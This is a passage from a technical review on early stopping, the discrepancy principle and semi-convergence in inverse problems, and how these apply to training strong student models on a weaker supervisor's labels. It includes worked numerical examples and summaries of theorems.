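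Stopping late can add little error in the effect but a lot in the cause. In the three-direction example, the expected squared error in the effect falls from 100 to a minimum of 0.0191 at about t = 230, then rises to 0.03 if the method never stops. That is a 57% increase, whereas the squared error in the cause grows 53-fold from its minimum. At t = 10,000, the squared error in the effect is only 26% above its minimum, but the squared error in the cause is more than 21 times its minimum.

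The final value of 0.03 is the squared size of the noise, with 0.01 from each of the three directions. Likewise, a student that copies its supervisor on every input has an error equal to the supervisor's.

The relevant norm depends on the purpose. A radiologist needs an accurate picture of the body, which is the cause, while someone who only wants to predict more measurements of the same kind needs an accurate effect. A student's accuracy is closer to the weak norm, because it depends on the student's answers, not the internal parameters that produce them.

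The distinction also matters for stopping rules, because the misfit, ‖y − Axₜ‖, measures a difference between effects and so gives direct information only about error in the weak norm. Blanchard and colleagues show that, after a correction for the noise, the squared misfit is an unbiased estimate of the unlearned signal in the weak norm. To extend their guarantees to the strong norm, they needed further assumptions about the filter and how the singular values decay.

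### When the error has a clear minimum

Early stopping helps most when the signal lies mainly in fast directions and the amplified noise mainly in slow ones. *Flow field tomography with uncertainty quantification using a Bayesian physics-informed neural network* (2021) makes this point about reconstructing gas flows, where early iterations add broad features and later ones add fine detail, which is more sensitive to data errors. Most flows of interest are largely made up of broad features, so semi-convergence is common, though one can construct a test object that doesn't produce it.

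The minimum error depends heavily on which directions contain the signal. Suppose the true components in the three-direction example are 1, 3 and 10 in the fast, medium and slow directions, instead of 10, 3 and 1. The total signal and the noise are unchanged, and the squared error still starts at 110 and ends at 101. But the minimum, reached at about t = 6,900, is now 51 instead of 1.92, because the method cannot recover the large slow component without also absorbing a lot of noise.

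Moving the noise can remove the minimum. If the signal is again 10, 3 and 1 but only the fast direction has noise, the squared error keeps falling, from 110 to 0.01, so longer training is always better even though the data are noisy. The fast direction absorbs its noise early, and continued progress in the other two always outweighs the error this adds.

If every direction has some random noise, the expected error must eventually rise. In a direction where the amplified noise has typical size n, the best share to fit is x²/(x² + n²), which is always less than 1. Once the method has passed this share in every direction, the expected error is rising in all of them. But the rise may be far too small to matter. For the fast direction in the original example, the best share is 99.99%, and fitting the rest raises that direction's squared error by only 0.01%.

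These are averages over many possible sets of noise, while a real problem has only one. Suppose there is a single direction, and the true component is 1:

| Amplified noise | Final estimate | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.3 | Falls from 1 to 0, then rises to 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | Falls steadily from 1 to 0.3 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | Rises steadily from 1 to 1.5 |

With noise of +0.3, the estimate passes the true value on its way from 0 to 1.3, and stopping at that point gives zero error. If the noise is −0.3, the estimate never reaches the true value, so stopping early makes the result worse. With noise of −1.5, the estimate moves in the wrong direction from the start, and the best choice is not to begin. *A twin error gauge for Kaczmarz's iterations* (2019) similarly notes that a minimum appears only when the falling and rising parts of the error combine in the right way.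 These differences don't show in the expected error, which is an average that treats positive and negative noise as equally likely. That assumption fails if the errors consistently point in one direction.

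## Where the mathematics of semi-convergence applies to a student model

For at least one kind of student, Showalter's filter describes training exactly. Medvedev and colleagues study two-layer networks in which the first layer computes fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine those features into an output. Their supervisor has few features and trains on ground truth until its weights are optimal, so all its remaining error comes from having too few features. The student has a practically unlimited number of features. Its trainable weights start at zero, and it learns from an unlimited supply of weak labels by gradient descent on squared error in very small steps.

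### The filter for a student

The student's output is a sum of patterns over the inputs, and the student learns each pattern at its own speed. Write φₖ for the k-th pattern, λₖ for its speed and cₖ for the amount of it in the weak labels. After training time t, the student is

f_t = Σ (1 − e^(−λₖt)) cₖφₖ

The expression in brackets is Showalter's filter, with the weak labels f_w replacing the data y. The patterns and speeds come from the network's kernel, which measures how similarly the features respond to two inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the patterns are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to sine waves. The network learns smooth patterns faster than detailed ones.

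A student's error corresponds to the error in the effect, which rose by only 57% after its minimum in the earlier three-direction example. But a student's error can rise to many times its minimum, because most of the supervisor's error may lie in patterns that the student learns slowly. The formula holds for any supervisor, whether or not its mistakes are random, and early stopping removes whatever mistakes lie in those slowly learned patterns.

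### Why slow patterns hold most of the supervisor's error

Each of the supervisor's features is a mixture of many patterns. The supervisor has only a few features to combine, so it can't reproduce the ground truth without including some of the other patterns. If the ground truth consists entirely of fast patterns, everything the supervisor outputs in the slow ones is error. A student that stops training at the right time has learned the fast patterns from the weak labels but almost none of the slow ones.

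Suppose that the ground truth is a single pattern with speed 1, and that answering zero everywhere would give a squared error of 1. The supervisor's squared error is 0.1. Because the supervisor has made the best possible use of its features, this error can divide in only one way. The supervisor reproduces the true pattern at 0.9 of its proper strength, which accounts for (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 of the error, and stray patterns account for the other 0.09. If the stray patterns all have speed 0.01, the student's squared error develops like this:

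| Time | Error in the true pattern | Error from stray patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.00001 | 0.186 |
| 7.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0005 | 0.0106 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| No stopping | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

At its best, the student's error is close to 0.01, the square of the supervisor's 0.1. It can't go lower because the weak labels contain the true pattern at only 0.9 of its strength. In this example, any supervisor error L consists of L² in the true pattern and L − L² in the stray patterns.

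Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks whose inputs vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. The student's error is at most about the square of the supervisor's, multiplied by the number of high-variance directions and some slowly growing factors. For networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, they prove that the student's error falls at least as fast as the supervisor's error to the power 1.49. That proof assumes the features behave statistically like Gaussian variables, an assumption other researchers have checked in several settings.

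In simulations, the student's lowest error came closer to scaling as the square of the supervisor's error. With ReLU supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384, it scaled as the supervisor's error to the power 1.85. In the linear networks the power was 2.03, and a supervisor error of 0.05 corresponded to a student error of about 0.0026. Each of these results required using the ground truth to choose when to stop training. The student's advantage disappeared when training ran to convergence.

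How precisely a developer has to time the stop depends on the gap in learning time between fast and slow patterns. The student needs to train for longer than 1/λ for the slowest pattern in the ground truth, but for much less than 1/λ for the patterns that contain mostly error. Typical inverse problems have no large gap between these times, but a high-dimensional sphere does, because each higher degree of harmonic takes longer to learn by a factor of at least roughly the number of dimensions.

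The ground truth may also contain both fast and slow patterns. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the student's error at every stopping time in the same kind of network. The error is again a falling squared bias plus a rising variance, but here the variance comes from the supervisor's random choice of features. When the whole ground truth has the same degree of detail, a well-chosen stopping time brings the student's error to the order of the supervisor's error squared. When the degree of detail varies, different parts of the truth can need incompatible stopping times. By the time the student has learned the slow part, it may have absorbed much of the supervisor's error in the faster patterns.

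The size of the supervisor's error doesn't determine how much of it the student inherits. Li and Cai (2026) make this point in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for a broad class of students whose outputs depend linearly on the weak labels. In their two constructed cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's squared error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

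### A limit on the improvement

However well a developer times the stop, a student of this kind can't improve on its supervisor without limit. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if L is the supervisor's squared error, on the scale where answering zero scores at most 1, then

student error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

For a supervisor error of 0.1, the student's error can't be lower than 0.0092. This minimum rises to 0.19 for a supervisor error of 0.5 and to 0.65 for an error of 0.9, so a supervisor that has barely learned the task can't produce a student with a small squared error.

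The proof requires both models to be shrinkage-optimal, meaning that multiplying all of a model's outputs by the same number between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer to its training labels. A student that starts from zero meets this condition whenever it stops training, because each component of its output lies between zero and the corresponding component of the weak labels, so shrinking the output can only move it further from those labels. Many other methods that pull a model towards zero also meet the condition. The features can be arbitrarily good and can come from pretraining, as long as the weights that combine them start at zero.

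Training a chain of students, each on the previous student's labels, doesn't remove the limit. The proven minimum for a chain is lower, at a quarter of the supervisor's error squared, but it holds for any number of students.

These limits concern squared error and don't carry over to classification accuracy. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and the supervisor's output is 0.1 times the correct answer plus stray patterns with a typical size of 0.3. The supervisor's squared error is 0.9. If the stray patterns follow a bell curve, its output has the correct sign about 63% of the time. A student that dropped the stray patterns and output only 0.1 times the correct answer would still have a squared error of 0.81, but it would classify every input correctly.

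### Starting from a pretrained solution

A student that begins fine-tuning with useful answers isn't shrinkage-optimal, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. Medvedev and colleagues compare such a student to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who doesn't speak Chinese. If the student is already better than its supervisor, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' student model was, the gap between them can be any size.

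The filter still works from such a start if the features stay fixed. It now applies to the difference between the weak labels and the student's initial output, so the error in each component becomes a weighted average:

error = (1 − γ) × (student's starting error) + γ × (supervisor's error)

Here γ is again the filter. If the student starts with an error of −0.2 in some component and the supervisor's error is +0.3, the student's error passes through zero when γ reaches 0.4, and then grows to 0.3. If the student starts at +0.1 instead, training makes that component worse from the first step. If the student starts at +0.3 and the supervisor's error is +0.1, the component improves steadily and there is no reason to stop.

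Pretraining can therefore make the best stopping time earlier or later. It can also remove the early improvement if, in every component, the student's starting error is smaller than the supervisor's and has the same sign.

### When fitting every weak label does no harm

A student trained on a finite set can fit every weak label without copying its supervisor on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions, including weak regularization, under which a student can fit almost any weak training labels nearly perfectly.

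Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student that fits every weak label exactly can be almost perfect on new inputs, even when its supervisor does barely better than guessing. The student is a linear classifier with many more features than weak labels. It uses the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly, which are the weights gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. In their setting, a small group of features varies much more than the rest, and one of them determines the correct answer.

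With too few weak labels, this student also performs no better than chance. With more, its error on new inputs approaches zero as the problem grows, although it has the capacity to fit the supervisor's labels perfectly. In this effect, which statisticians call benign overfitting, the faint true signal in the labels builds up in the feature that matters, while the adjustments needed to fit wrong labels spread over a huge number of minor features and have little effect on new inputs.

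The result also assumes there are not too many weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features. They expect this even with fewer labels if the supervisor relies mostly on a direction that has moderate variance among the student's features.

Oh and colleagues find both kinds of behaviour in their network, which learns its own features. They prove that when data are scarce, fitting every label gives a low test error if the number of examples is above a threshold, and a substantial error if the number is below a similar threshold. When data are abundant, accuracy peaks early and then falls, as in their run with 20,000 examples. They remark that Medvedev and colleagues' student needs early stopping because it trains on the whole population of inputs, and that training on a finite set doesn't strictly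 require it.

| Analysis | Weak labels | What the student can change | Is early stopping needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | Unlimited | Weights on fixed features | Yes |
| Wu and Sahai | Fewer than the features | Weights on fixed features | No, with enough labels |
| Oh and colleagues, scarce data | Few enough to memorise through noise | Features | No, above a threshold |
| Oh and colleagues, abundant data | Enough to learn the signals before the noise | Features | Yes, in experiments |

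The amount of data explains most of the disagreement. Both sides include results with fixed features and results with changing features. The outcome depends on whether the student can fit the wrong labels using details that don't recur in new inputs, or has to change something that also affects its other answers.

Unlimited data is a more useful idealisation than benign overfitting for the large reward models of Burns and colleagues, even though a large language model has far more parameters than a typical fine-tuning set has labels. These reward models lost accuracy during their first pass through the data, when every step used examples they had not yet trained on. The student of Medvedev and colleagues likewise draws a new example for each step. Wu and Sahai analyse benign overfitting in a student that has fitted its training set exactly, which usually takes a language model several passes.

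### Whether fine-tuning behaves like a fixed kernel

A language model's features can change during fine-tuning. If its weights move only slightly, though, a straight-line approximation may be good enough:

new output ≈ pretrained output + (change in weights) · (gradient at the pretrained weights)

The gradients then act as fixed features, and the overlap between the gradients at two inputs defines the neural tangent kernel. Under squared error and gradient descent, the weighted average for a pretrained start applies on the training inputs, and one could calculate its patterns and speeds before training. Researchers call training with fixed features lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change.

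*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that the kernel of a sufficiently wide transformer stays nearly constant when training starts from pretrained weights. The paper's error bound has a bias term, a variance term and a third term for changes in the kernel. The third term accumulates during training, which is a further reason to stop early.

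The theory's assumptions fit weak supervision poorly. Label errors are assumed to be independent and to average zero, but a weak supervisor's mistakes often follow a pattern. The proof also assumes that the pretrained weights are close to the random weights from which pretraining began, which is hard to reconcile with a model that learned most of what it knows in pretraining. Experiments on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested whether the kernel predicts how much data a task needs, and it ranked the tasks correctly. The theory's best stopping time could not be computed for these runs, so a validation set was used instead.

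Direct measurements are mixed. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3 and found an average weight change below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They take this as support for the kernel approximation, although they use the approximation to predict which training choices will work, not to describe training exactly. They also examined kernels for single positions in the text in three models of different sizes, and found that the sum of all the eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one, so a few fast patterns dominated. That is encouraging for early stopping, but a developer can't tell from it whether a supervisor's errors lie in the slow patterns.

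A small change in weights is weak evidence that a model has stayed close to its straight-line approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured both distances. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. These are their results on a sentiment task at one point in training:

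| Strength of penalty | Distance from pretrained weights | Distance from the approximation's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| None | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty halved the largest gap between the model and its approximation, though it also lowered accuracy. But the model without a penalty moved furthest from its pretrained weights and yet stayed closer to the approximation than the model with a penalty of 0.1. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that earlier experiments found kernel-like behaviour in some fine-tuning runs but not in others.

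Part of the variation may come from the weights that pretraining started with. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which fine-tuning can be lazy or rich, depending on the size of the initial weights and how that size differs between layers. Small initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse its pretrained features and refine them. The same settings affected how well image classifiers and small transformers generalized after fine-tuning.

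Rich training is a serious problem for a stopping rule based on fixed learning speeds, because as the features adapt to the labels, the network can come to learn quickly a pattern that it would at first have learned slowly. For example, if the supervisor consistently prefers long answers, the student could develop features that make this preference easier to learn, which would leave less time to stop training before the student learns it. None of these fine-tuning studies measured whether this happens with weak labels.

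Language models also rarely train on squared error. With squared error, the gradient for each output is proportional to the output's distance from the label, so each pattern approaches its target independently. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and text, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. That probability is a nonlinear function of the model's outputs, so the patterns affect one another's progress. If each label gives one answer a probability of 1, the outputs also have no finite target and can keep growing after all the model's answers match the labels.

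Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW may matter more, because they change how fast the student learns each pattern. They divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If two weights control separate patterns and one has gradients a hundred times larger than the other's, ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times faster, while an adaptive optimiser moves both at about the same rate to begin with. A student stopped early is then much less likely to have learned one pattern without the other. Real patterns involve many weights, so the effect is usually less extreme, but speeds calculated for gradient descent may still be badly wrong.

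The mathematics applies exactly if a developer freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new final layer, with squared error and plain gradient descent. The features then stay fixed, so the developer can calculate every λₖ from the training inputs before using any weak labels. This would probably reduce accuracy, since EleutherAI's classifiers on frozen activations generally did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Even in this case, as Li and Cai point out, the student is linear in the weak labels only if the stopping time doesn't depend on them. A stopping rule based on the misfit violates this condition, so it needs separate guarantees.

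## The discrepancy principle: stopping when the misfit equals the noise

For linear inverse problems, guarantees of this kind go back decades. V. A. Morozov set out the discrepancy principle in 1966. If the noise ε in the data y = Ax + ε has size at most δ, the rule stops at the first step t where

‖y − Axₜ‖ ≤ τδ

The left side is the misfit, and τ is a safety factor, slightly above 1, that the user fixes in advance.

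The reasoning is the same as for a student and its weak labels. Even the true cause x has a misfit of ‖ε‖, so Benning and Burger argue that there is no particular reason to continue once an estimate's misfit has reached that level.

Many wrong estimates also have a misfit of δ, so reaching that level does not make an estimate right. A misfit of τδ guarantees only that the error in the effect is at most (1 + τ)δ. The rule works because methods such as Landweber's fit the fast directions first. If they fitted the slow directions first, the error in the cause could be very large at the same misfit.

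The safety factor ensures that the iteration can reach the threshold. When there are more measurements than unknowns, the noise may include a part that A cannot produce from any cause, so no estimate can fit it. That part is never larger than δ, so with τ above 1 the misfit eventually falls below τδ.

### Why the error still falls while the misfit is large

Write r = y − Axₜ for the part of the data that the current estimate has not explained. Landweber's next estimate is xₜ + ηAᵀr. If the step size η is small enough to keep ηλ at or below 1 in every direction, expanding the squared error gives

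‖xₜ₊₁ − x‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x‖² − η‖r‖(‖r‖ − 2δ)

Each step therefore reduces the error as long as the misfit is above 2δ. The unexplained part r combines missing signal with noise, and the noise contributes at most δ. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) conclude that τ should be below 2, since a larger value would stop the iteration while the error was still certain to fall. With very small steps, as in Showalter's method, the same calculation guarantees that the error falls until the misfit reaches δ. Below that level, the error may rise or fall.

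In the earlier three-direction example, the noise has an expected squared size of 0.03, so δ is about 0.17. If the expected squared misfit stands in for the misfit of a single run, the rule stops Showalter's method at these times:

| τ | Stopping time | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 80 | 3.1 |
| Best stopping time | 220 | 1.9 |

All three values of τ stop too early, but each gives an error far below the 110 at the start and the 101 reached without stopping. The rule stops early because the misfit measures error in the effects rather than in the cause. At time 80, the signal still missing from the medium direction adds 1.8 to the squared error in the cause but only 0.018 to the squared misfit.

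### What the rule guarantees as the noise shrinks

The classical theorem says that, for any τ above 1, the iteration stops after finitely many steps, and the stopped estimate approaches the true cause as δ goes to zero. How fast it does so depends on how much of the signal lies in slow directions. Mathematicians describe this with a source condition, which requires each component of the signal to have the form

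xᵢ = λᵢʳvᵢ

where the vector v has size at most ρ. A larger r means a smoother signal, with less in the slow directions. By time t, the unlearned signal is then at most about ρt⁻ʳ, and the absorbed noise is at most about δ√t. The two are equal at

t = (ρ/δ)^(2/(2r+1))

and the error at that time is of the order of

ρ^(1/(2r+1)) δ^(2r/(2r+1))

The discrepancy principle achieves an error of this order for Landweber iteration, even if the user doesn't know r or ρ. Under a mild condition on the singular values, no method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If r is 1/2, the error is proportional to √δ, so reducing the noise 100-fold reduces the error 10-fold.

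Setting τ very close to 1 weakens the guarantee. The classical bound on the squared error grows roughly like (τ − 1)^(−2/(2r+1)), according to *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer, 2026). When r is 1/2, lowering τ from 1.1 to 1.01 makes the bound about ten times larger. The theorem also requires a valid δ, and in this worst-case setting no rule can guarantee convergence without one.

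### Random noise

The classical theorem covers the worst possible noise of a given size. Random noise is easier to handle in one respect, because independent errors partly cancel, but its exact size varies between datasets. Suppose the data have D coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance s². The squared size of the noise is then Ds² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2D)·s². For D = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.014.

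The right threshold is easiest to see in truncated singular value decomposition (truncated SVD), a method that fits one direction completely at each step, starting with the largest singular value. After m steps, the remaining D − m directions each contribute s² of noise to the squared misfit, so

expected squared misfit = unlearned signal − ms² + Ds²

where the unlearned signal is the squared error it causes in the effect. The term ms² is the noise that the method has absorbed, also measured in the effect. The expected squared misfit therefore equals Ds² exactly at the balanced oracle for the error in the effect, where the unlearned signal equals the absorbed noise. Methods that fit each direction gradually satisfy the equation only approximately, but Blanchard and colleagues show that Ds² is a good threshold for them too.

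With random noise, the natural value of τ is thus 1. A larger value can stop training too early when D is large. If D is 10,000 and τ is 1.1, the squared threshold is 1.21Ds², and the rule stops while the unlearned signal still exceeds the absorbed noise by 2,100s². In *Discretisation-Adaptive Regularisation of Statistical Inverse Problems*, Jahn (2022) confirms that a τ above 1 typically stops too early when D is large, but warns that τ = 1 can be unstable. Jahn instead keeps τ above 1 and applies the rule to coarser versions of the data, which have fewer coordinates and so less total noise. The procedure favours the version with the latest stopping time and checks that it is not too coarse.

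### Why the best stopping time has to be late enough

Each step of truncated SVD fits some noise, which lowers the squared misfit by s² on average, so a random change of √(2D)·s² in the squared misfit can shift the stopping time by √(2D) steps. For D = 10,000, that is 141 steps. An error of that size matters little if the best stopping time is step 1,300, but if it is step 40, the rule may stop several times later than it should.

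A cleverer use of the misfit can't solve this. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation*, proved a limit for every rule that decides at each step whether to stop, using only the misfit and the directions fitted so far. Their proof compares two signals. One is simple, with an early best stopping time. The other is identical in the early directions but has an extra component in a later, slower one. The argument has three steps:

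1. A rule that does well on the simple signal must stop early at least some of the time, because continuing far past the best step would absorb too much noise.
2. If the extra component adds much less than √D·s² to the squared misfit, random variation hides it. The rule then stops early on the second signal almost as often as on the first.
3. Whenever it does, it misses the extra component completely. This component can be large in the cause even though its effect is small, because the singular value in that direction is small.

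With the constants in the proof, the rule's expected squared error on the second signal is at least 5% of the squared size of everything it misses.

The √D threshold comes from comparing two sources of error. The hidden component can add about √D·s² to the squared error in the effect, while a method that runs for m steps absorbs ms² of noise anyway. The first error is relatively small only if m is at least about √D. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the simple rule comes within a constant factor of the lowest expected error when the best stopping time is that late and the singular values shrink like a power of the step number. Exponentially shrinking singular values are harder to handle because running √D extra steps can then amplify the noise enormously.

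The noise level must also be accurate. The guarantee allows an error of about √D·s² in the squared threshold, which is a relative error of 1/√D, or 1% when D is 10,000. This requirement gets stricter as the number of coordinates, D, grows.

Blanchard and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of three signals, with D = 10,000 and s = 0.01. The best steps to stop at were 43, 504 and 1,331. The rule's error was usually close to the lowest possible for the two signals that needed more steps, but about twice as large for the signal that needed only 43.

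They repair the rule by adding a second stage. The method runs to a step somewhat later than √D before it starts checking the misfit. If the misfit is already below the threshold, the best step may have been earlier, so the user chooses among the saved estimates with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC favors estimates that fit the data well but penalizes the noise that each additional direction is expected to add. Even when the best stopping time is early, the combined procedure's error is within a constant factor of the best error, plus a small term.

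In the simulation, checking began at step 329. The signal that needed 43 steps went to the second stage in 994 of the 1,000 runs, and its error fell considerably, while the signal that needed 1,331 steps never went to the second stage. The procedure was about 30 times faster than applying AIC to all 10,000 steps. It still needs the noise variance, which appears in both the threshold and AIC.

### Learning a function from noisy labels

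Celisse and Wahl apply the discrepancy principle to kernel learning, where the data are n examples with noisy numerical labels and the aim is to predict the correct values. They assume that the user knows the variance of the label noise, s². Training stops when the mean squared misfit falls to s². With high probability, the resulting squared error is at most a constant times

lowest expected squared error + s²/√n

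plus a smaller term. The term s²/√n is the same random variation as before, with one coordinate per label and an average in place of a sum.

How much this term matters depends on the function. If s² is 1 and there are 10,000 labels, the term is 0.01. That is minor if the best achievable squared error is 0.05, but large if it is 0.001. The rule therefore suits hard targets, which are functions too rough for the kernel to represent exactly. For these, Celisse and Wahl prove that the rule can reach the best possible rate even when the function's roughness is unknown. For easier targets, the best error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and they call the plain rule "useless when estimating smooth functions".

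Their remedy is to smooth the misfit before comparing it with the noise. Most of its random variation comes from slow patterns that a well-timed run would never fit. The smoothed rule multiplies the squared misfit in each pattern by a weight such as

λ / (λ + 1/T)

where λ is the pattern's learning speed and T is a time that the user chooses. The weight is close to 1 for patterns that training learns well before T, and close to 0 for much slower ones. The sum of the weights, N, acts as the effective number of patterns. The threshold becomes s²N/n, and the random variation falls from about s²/√n to about s²√N/n. With 10,000 labels and an N of 100, it is ten times smaller.

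A single choice of T works only for a limited range of functions. On Celisse and Wahl's scale of smoothness, where easy targets begin at 1/2, one version of the rule is optimal from 1/2 to 3/2. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, show that training stops early if T is too large or too small. Their version checks many values of T, each about 2.7 times the one before, and stops only when the smoothed misfit is below its threshold for all of them. It is optimal for every degree of smoothness if the kernel can represent the target.

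Nguyen and Mücke also extend the guarantee to very wide neural networks that behave like a fixed kernel and use the data to choose the width. Like Sun and Raskutti, they assume that label errors average to zero.

### Other ways to choose a stopping time

If the user knows the signal's smoothness r, the balance-point formula gives the stopping time before training starts. With ρ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it gives t = 100 when r is 1/2 and t = 10 when r is 3/2. But r is rarely known, and a wrong guess can change the stopping time by a large factor.

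Cross-validation repeats the usual check on held-out data with different splits, and it doesn't require knowing the noise level. But it leaves less data for training, and its estimates are unreliable when the sample is small. Ziebell and colleagues point out that it also suits inverse problems badly when the whole dataset is one observation, such as a single photograph. Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Conditional Moment Models via the Discrepancy Principle*, add that cross-validation typically minimises error in the effect, not in the cause.

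Lepskii's balancing method compares the estimates from many stopping times. If a later estimate differs from an earlier one by more than noise could explain, the earlier one must have missed some signal. The method chooses the point after which further iterations change the estimate by no more than the noise would. Like the discrepancy principle, it requires knowing the noise level. The √D limit does not apply, because the choice is made using later estimates as well. However, the user has to compute all those estimates, and the error bound is often worse by a logarithmic factor.

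### Nonlinear models and random training steps

The basic theory assumes a linear problem and a method, such as Landweber's, that uses all the data at every step. Several extensions relax these assumptions. *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems* (Hucker and Reiß, 2024) covers conjugate gradients, a faster method whose filter depends on the noisy data. The rule still works, and the error bound has the same √D·s² term.

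For nonlinear problems, the usual theory requires a straight-line approximation to be fairly accurate near the solution. Its error can be at most a fraction c of the actual change in the output, and the safety factor must satisfy

τ > (1 + c) / (1 − c)

τ must be above 1.5 when c is 0.2, and above 3 when c is 0.5. Gao, Lu and Tian (2026), in *Anderson-Accelerated Landweber Iteration with Regularization Guarantees for Nonlinear Ill-Posed Problems*, prove that the rule still gives convergence under this condition when the iteration is accelerated. They had to limit how far the acceleration could move each estimate, because a step that reduces the misfit quickly may do so by fitting noise. They also note that users rarely know c precisely.

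Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random part of the data at each step. Earlier work on the discrepancy principle for plain SGD showed that the method stops and converges, but not how large the error is when it stops. Jahn and colleagues study SGD on linear problems, with a constant step size and one data point per step, and prove that the rule achieves the classical error rate, up to a factor that depends on the step size and the data.

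Choosing data points at random keeps the misfit higher, so τ has to be larger. It must exceed 1/(1 − ν), where ν grows with the step size and can be at most 1/4 in their theorem. When ν is 1/4, τ must exceed 4/3. In their simulations, a τ only just above 1 could make the method stop much too late, or not at all within the allotted steps. The proof covers only fairly rough signals, with r below 1/2. It also requires computing the misfit on the full dataset, although doing so once per epoch can be enough. Estimating the misfit from a sample of the data would need further theory.

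## Applying the discrepancy principle to weak labels

To apply the discrepancy principle to a strong student, put the weak labels in place of the noisy data and the supervisor's error in place of the noise. Training then stops at the first time t when

‖f_t − f_w‖ ≤ δ

The discrepancy principle stops training when the student differs from its supervisor by as much as the supervisor differs from the ground truth. For class labels, this happens when the student's agreement with the supervisor reaches the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student with perfect answers would agree with it on those 70%. The safety factor can be 1, because a student that can imitate its supervisor will eventually reach the threshold.

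No published paper appears to propose this rule for weak-to-strong training. It is an inference from two literatures, and nobody seems to have tested it on a language model. Nguyen and Mücke propose a similar rule for wide neural networks, but they assume that label errors average to zero, which does not fit a supervisor that always answers a given question the same way.

### What the rule guarantees

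When the misfit equals δ, the student's error can be anything from zero to twice the supervisor's, and a single pattern is enough to produce either extreme. Suppose the true strength of the pattern is 1 and the student starts from 0:

- If the supervisor exaggerates the pattern, at 1.25, then δ is 0.25 and the rule stops the student at exactly 1.
- If the supervisor understates it, at 0.75, then δ is again 0.25, but the rule stops the student at 0.5. The student's error is now 0.5, twice the supervisor's.

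In general, the student's error is the difference between two vectors: the supervisor's error, f_w − f*, and the part of the weak labels that the student has not yet fitted, f_w − f_t. Both have length δ when the rule stops training, so

squared error = 2δ²(1 − c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. If c is 1, everything the student has left unfitted is supervisor error, and the student has found the truth. If c is 0.5, the student is only as good as its supervisor, and below that it is worse.

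When noise is random and spread over many directions, c is close to 1, because most of the noise lies in directions that the model has barely begun to fit when training stops at the right time. With a weak supervisor, c depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes, and δ measures only their size.

### The misfit-gain theorem

A theorem about weak-to-strong training seems at first to promise much more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

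student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − squared misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the squared misfit. If this bound held when the rule stops training, the right-hand side would be δ² − δ² = 0, so the student would have no error.

The proof is geometric. It treats each function from inputs to answers as a point, and the functions the student could learn as a set of points.

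1. Training to the end takes the student to the point in this set that is nearest to the weak labels.
2. The ground truth is also in the set. The set is convex, so it contains the whole straight line from the student to the truth.
3. At the student's position, the angle between the direction to the truth and the direction to the weak labels is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the weak labels, but no point in the set is closer.
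4. The student, the truth and the weak labels thus form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. By Pythagoras's theorem, extended to such triangles, δ² is at least the squared error plus the squared misfit.

The misfit that remains after full training consists of supervisor errors that the student cannot represent, so a larger misfit means that the student has excluded more of them.

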